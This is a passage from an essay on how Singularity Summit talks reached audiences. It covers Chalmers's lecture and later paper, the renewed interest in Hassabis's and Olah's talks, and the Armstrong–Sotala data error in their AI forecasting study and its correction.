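Recommendations are easier to find than audience numbers, but they are much weaker evidence of reach. The blogger at The New Atlantis who put Chalmers first among the 2009 videos also chose Peter Thiel's economic case for the Singularity and a discussion with the software designer Stephen Wolfram. A second group, which the blogger called "worthwhile, revealing, or at least entertaining", contained Brad Templeton's talk on self-driving electric vehicles, Jürgen Schmidhuber's on creativity (lively, "if silly") and only the part of Michael Nielsen's talk that explained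 quantum computing.

Another blogger later picked eleven talks of particular interest from *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. Five were by Kurzweil, and three of the other six featured the novelists Cory Doctorow, Vernor Vinge and David Brin. The New Atlantis's list covered only the 2009 Summit. Two of the eleven talks came from that Summit, both by Kurzweil, and The New Atlantis had picked neither.

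In December 2011, Kurzweil's own website presented Summit talks by Kurzweil, crediting the Singularity Institute. It described two of them, on the growth of information technology and on critics of the Singularity, as talks from the 2011 Summit. MIRI's archive page lists both under 2009, so anyone comparing view counts by year could count them under the wrong year.

The Institute's newsletters featured one talk a month after the 2012 Summit: Luke Muehlhauser's in November, Julia Galef's in December and Jaan Tallinn's in January. None of the three issues gave the number of viewers. Muehlhauser ran the Institute, and the newsletter promoted his e-book after describing his talk. Galef's talk was about the work of the Center for Applied Rationality, a new organisation that had grown out of the Institute and taught people to reason better. The January issue called Tallinn's talk "mind-bending"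 and praised its animations.

Being featured in the newsletter may have brought these three talks a larger audience than others on the programme. But the choices mostly show what the Institute wanted its supporters to see. All three talks are also from the same year, so they don't show which talks reached the most people at the six earlier Summits.

### Chalmers's lecture and the paper that followed

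Responses to Chalmers's talk are the best documented. Wood (2009), who was in the hall, posted the first, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, on the second morning of the Summit. Wood called Chalmers "the star speaker of the day" and complained that several other speakers were bad at PowerPoint. Nobody reported a video until a month later, so the post is evidence about the live event rather than the recording.

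Chalmers then turned the lecture into a paper, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. It starts from the idea that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better than people at designing machines. It could build a machine more intelligent than itself, which could do the same, and so on. Chalmers had been interested in the idea since his student days, but said the invitation to the Summit had spurred him to work on it further.

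The paper seems to have led people back to the video. Danaylov (2010), in *Philosopher David Chalmers on the Singularity*, posted the recording on 9 April, five months after it first went online, with a link to the paper below it. The two bloggers who embedded the recording from Vimeo that spring put it next to the opening of the paper.

Chalmers also gave versions of the lecture elsewhere. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), an evening lecture at Oxford on 10 May, was advertised as covering the argument for an intelligence explosion and whether people could be part of the world after it. *The Singularity and Simulation*, a post on a philosophy blog, recommended a video of the talk, but its writer had seen Chalmers give it in person at the City University of New York's Graduate Center the previous Wednesday. So a link to a video doesn't show that the writer discovered the argument by watching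 it.

By January 2013 MIRI was crediting Chalmers's "two papers on the singularity" with introducing the subject to mainstream philosophers. The second was presumably his reply to commentators on the first. MIRI was probably right to credit the papers rather than the Summit. The Summit mattered because it prompted the first paper, which reached philosophers who would never have looked through a conference's video channel.

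MIRI's archive page has no transcript of Chalmers's talk, and the paper isn't a reliable guide to the talk's wording or to every view he expressed in it. One reader thought Chalmers had since toned down his ideas about developing AI in isolation from the outside world. Anyone who wants to know what he told the New York audience has to listen to the audio.

### Hassabis, Olah and later fame

Demis Hassabis's talk instead gained interest because he became famous. Two days before the 2010 Summit, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) introduced him as a research fellow at University College London and a former video game designer, and didn't mention DeepMind. In the interview, he said he wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses without copying its cells and connections.

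DeepMind's staff recall in the documentary *The Thinking Game* (2025) that the company kept itself secret for its first two years, with no website and an undisclosed office. A public talk that one of its founders gave in 2010 is therefore rare, and people telling the company's story would understandably want it.

*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, opens with Hassabis walking on stage in San Francisco. It describes his deliberate walk, his brief smile and his pause before saying the letters "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. Hodson almost certainly watched the video, because MIRI's transcript of the talk would not have included the smile, and someone who was in the hall would be unlikely to remember such details nine years later.

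The documentary seems to use the footage itself. About four minutes in, someone introduces Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, as a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and classical ballet. Legg then asks whether machines are really becoming more intelligent, which fits the title of his own 2010 Summit talk, "Universal measures of intelligence". The line about "different approaches to building AGI" that Hodson quoted from Hassabis follows soon afterwards. Nobody on the soundtrack names the Summit at that point.

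Deciphr AI's automatic summary of the film *The Thinking Game* links to the full film on YouTube. The few seconds of Summit footage in the film may well have reached more people than most complete Summit talks, but those views are counted for the film, and viewers have no particular reason to look for the original recording.

Other recent accounts cover DeepMind's early funding. According to the documentary, Thiel, who had co-founded the Summit, was the company's first big investor. A Less Wrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was so contrarian, but by late 2012 found it too expensive and too mainstream. In McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled pitching investors in 2010 on a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and said people were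 "quite confused". These accounts make 2010 more interesting, but they don't necessarily lead readers to the recording.

By contrast, Chris Olah's 2012 talk contained no early signs of Olah's later work. It was about multiplicative calculus, and the moderator introduced Olah as a member of a Toronto hackers' club who was writing software for 3D printing. Olah later worked at leading AI laboratories and became known for research into what happens inside neural networks.

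An ordinary derivative measures how much to add to a quantity over time, while a multiplicative derivative measures how much to multiply it by. For steady exponential growth, the multiplicative derivative is constant. Olah's example was a colony of bacteria whose growth rate rose and fell because the students had put it near a radiator. He told the audience that the method had no great predictive power but was useful because it made such trends easier to think about.

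Interest in Olah's career has not obviously led to interest in this talk. 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* discusses how the Thiel Fellowship's $100,000 persuaded adults who had been unsupportive. Olah spoke at the Summit because of the fellowship, but that passage is about the fellowship rather than the talk. The archive also lists the recording under "Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows", so a view could be for any of four speakers.

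### When a finding goes wrong after the talk

An old recording can keep spreading a claim after its author has corrected it. The clearest case is Stuart Armstrong's 2012 talk, *How We're Predicting AI*, which presented a study of forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute based the study on 95 dated predictions from a database the Institute had commissioned.

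Armstrong showed the audience graphs of expert and non-expert predictions and pointed out how similar they looked. Both groups often put AI 15 to 25 years away. He said there was "no evidence that experts have any predictive advantage" and that a listener's guess was probably as good as an expert's, "which is bad". *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the published version, also describes the two groups' predictions as indistinguishable.

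The graphs did not compare experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one of these was "expert authority". Grace took this to cover both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had given for experts and non-experts.

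An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument could therefore be classed among the "non-experts". Rodney Brooks, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, all Summit speakers, each appeared in both groups because the spreadsheet contained more than one prediction by each. In a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. He was embarrassed, but pleased that they had shared the data and so let someone catch the error. Armstrong had also invited the Summit audience to look at the data online.

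Armstrong redid the comparison for Grace's post, this time sorting people by what they did. If the groups made similar predictions, the rows below would look similar.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

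People working directly on general AI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, and people outside the field were the most doubtful. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the data with 65 predictions, shows the same split between researchers. In predictions made since 2000, the median date by which researchers thought AI was more likely than not was 2033 for those working on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Those dates are rough because the first group had only 13 people and the second had 16.

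A difference between groups does not mean that either group was right. Sotala pointed out that there were other reasons to distrust expert timelines. The experts disagreed widely, many earlier predictions had failed, and psychological research suggested that expertise in this area would be very hard to develop. Those reasons still support Armstrong's advice to be less certain. The talk's finding that people don't tend to predict AI for just before their own deaths also holds up, because AI Impacts found almost no relation in the cleaned-up data between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait.

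MIRI's warning that "the findings in this paper are based on a dataset error" is therefore too broad, because the error affected only one of several comparisons. The warning is also easy to miss. It is in a note added to the Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter, and people who find the talk through the archive page get the audio and transcript without it. Armstrong's blog post about the talk has no correction either, and still includes his claim that readers' gut feeling is as good as any expert's.
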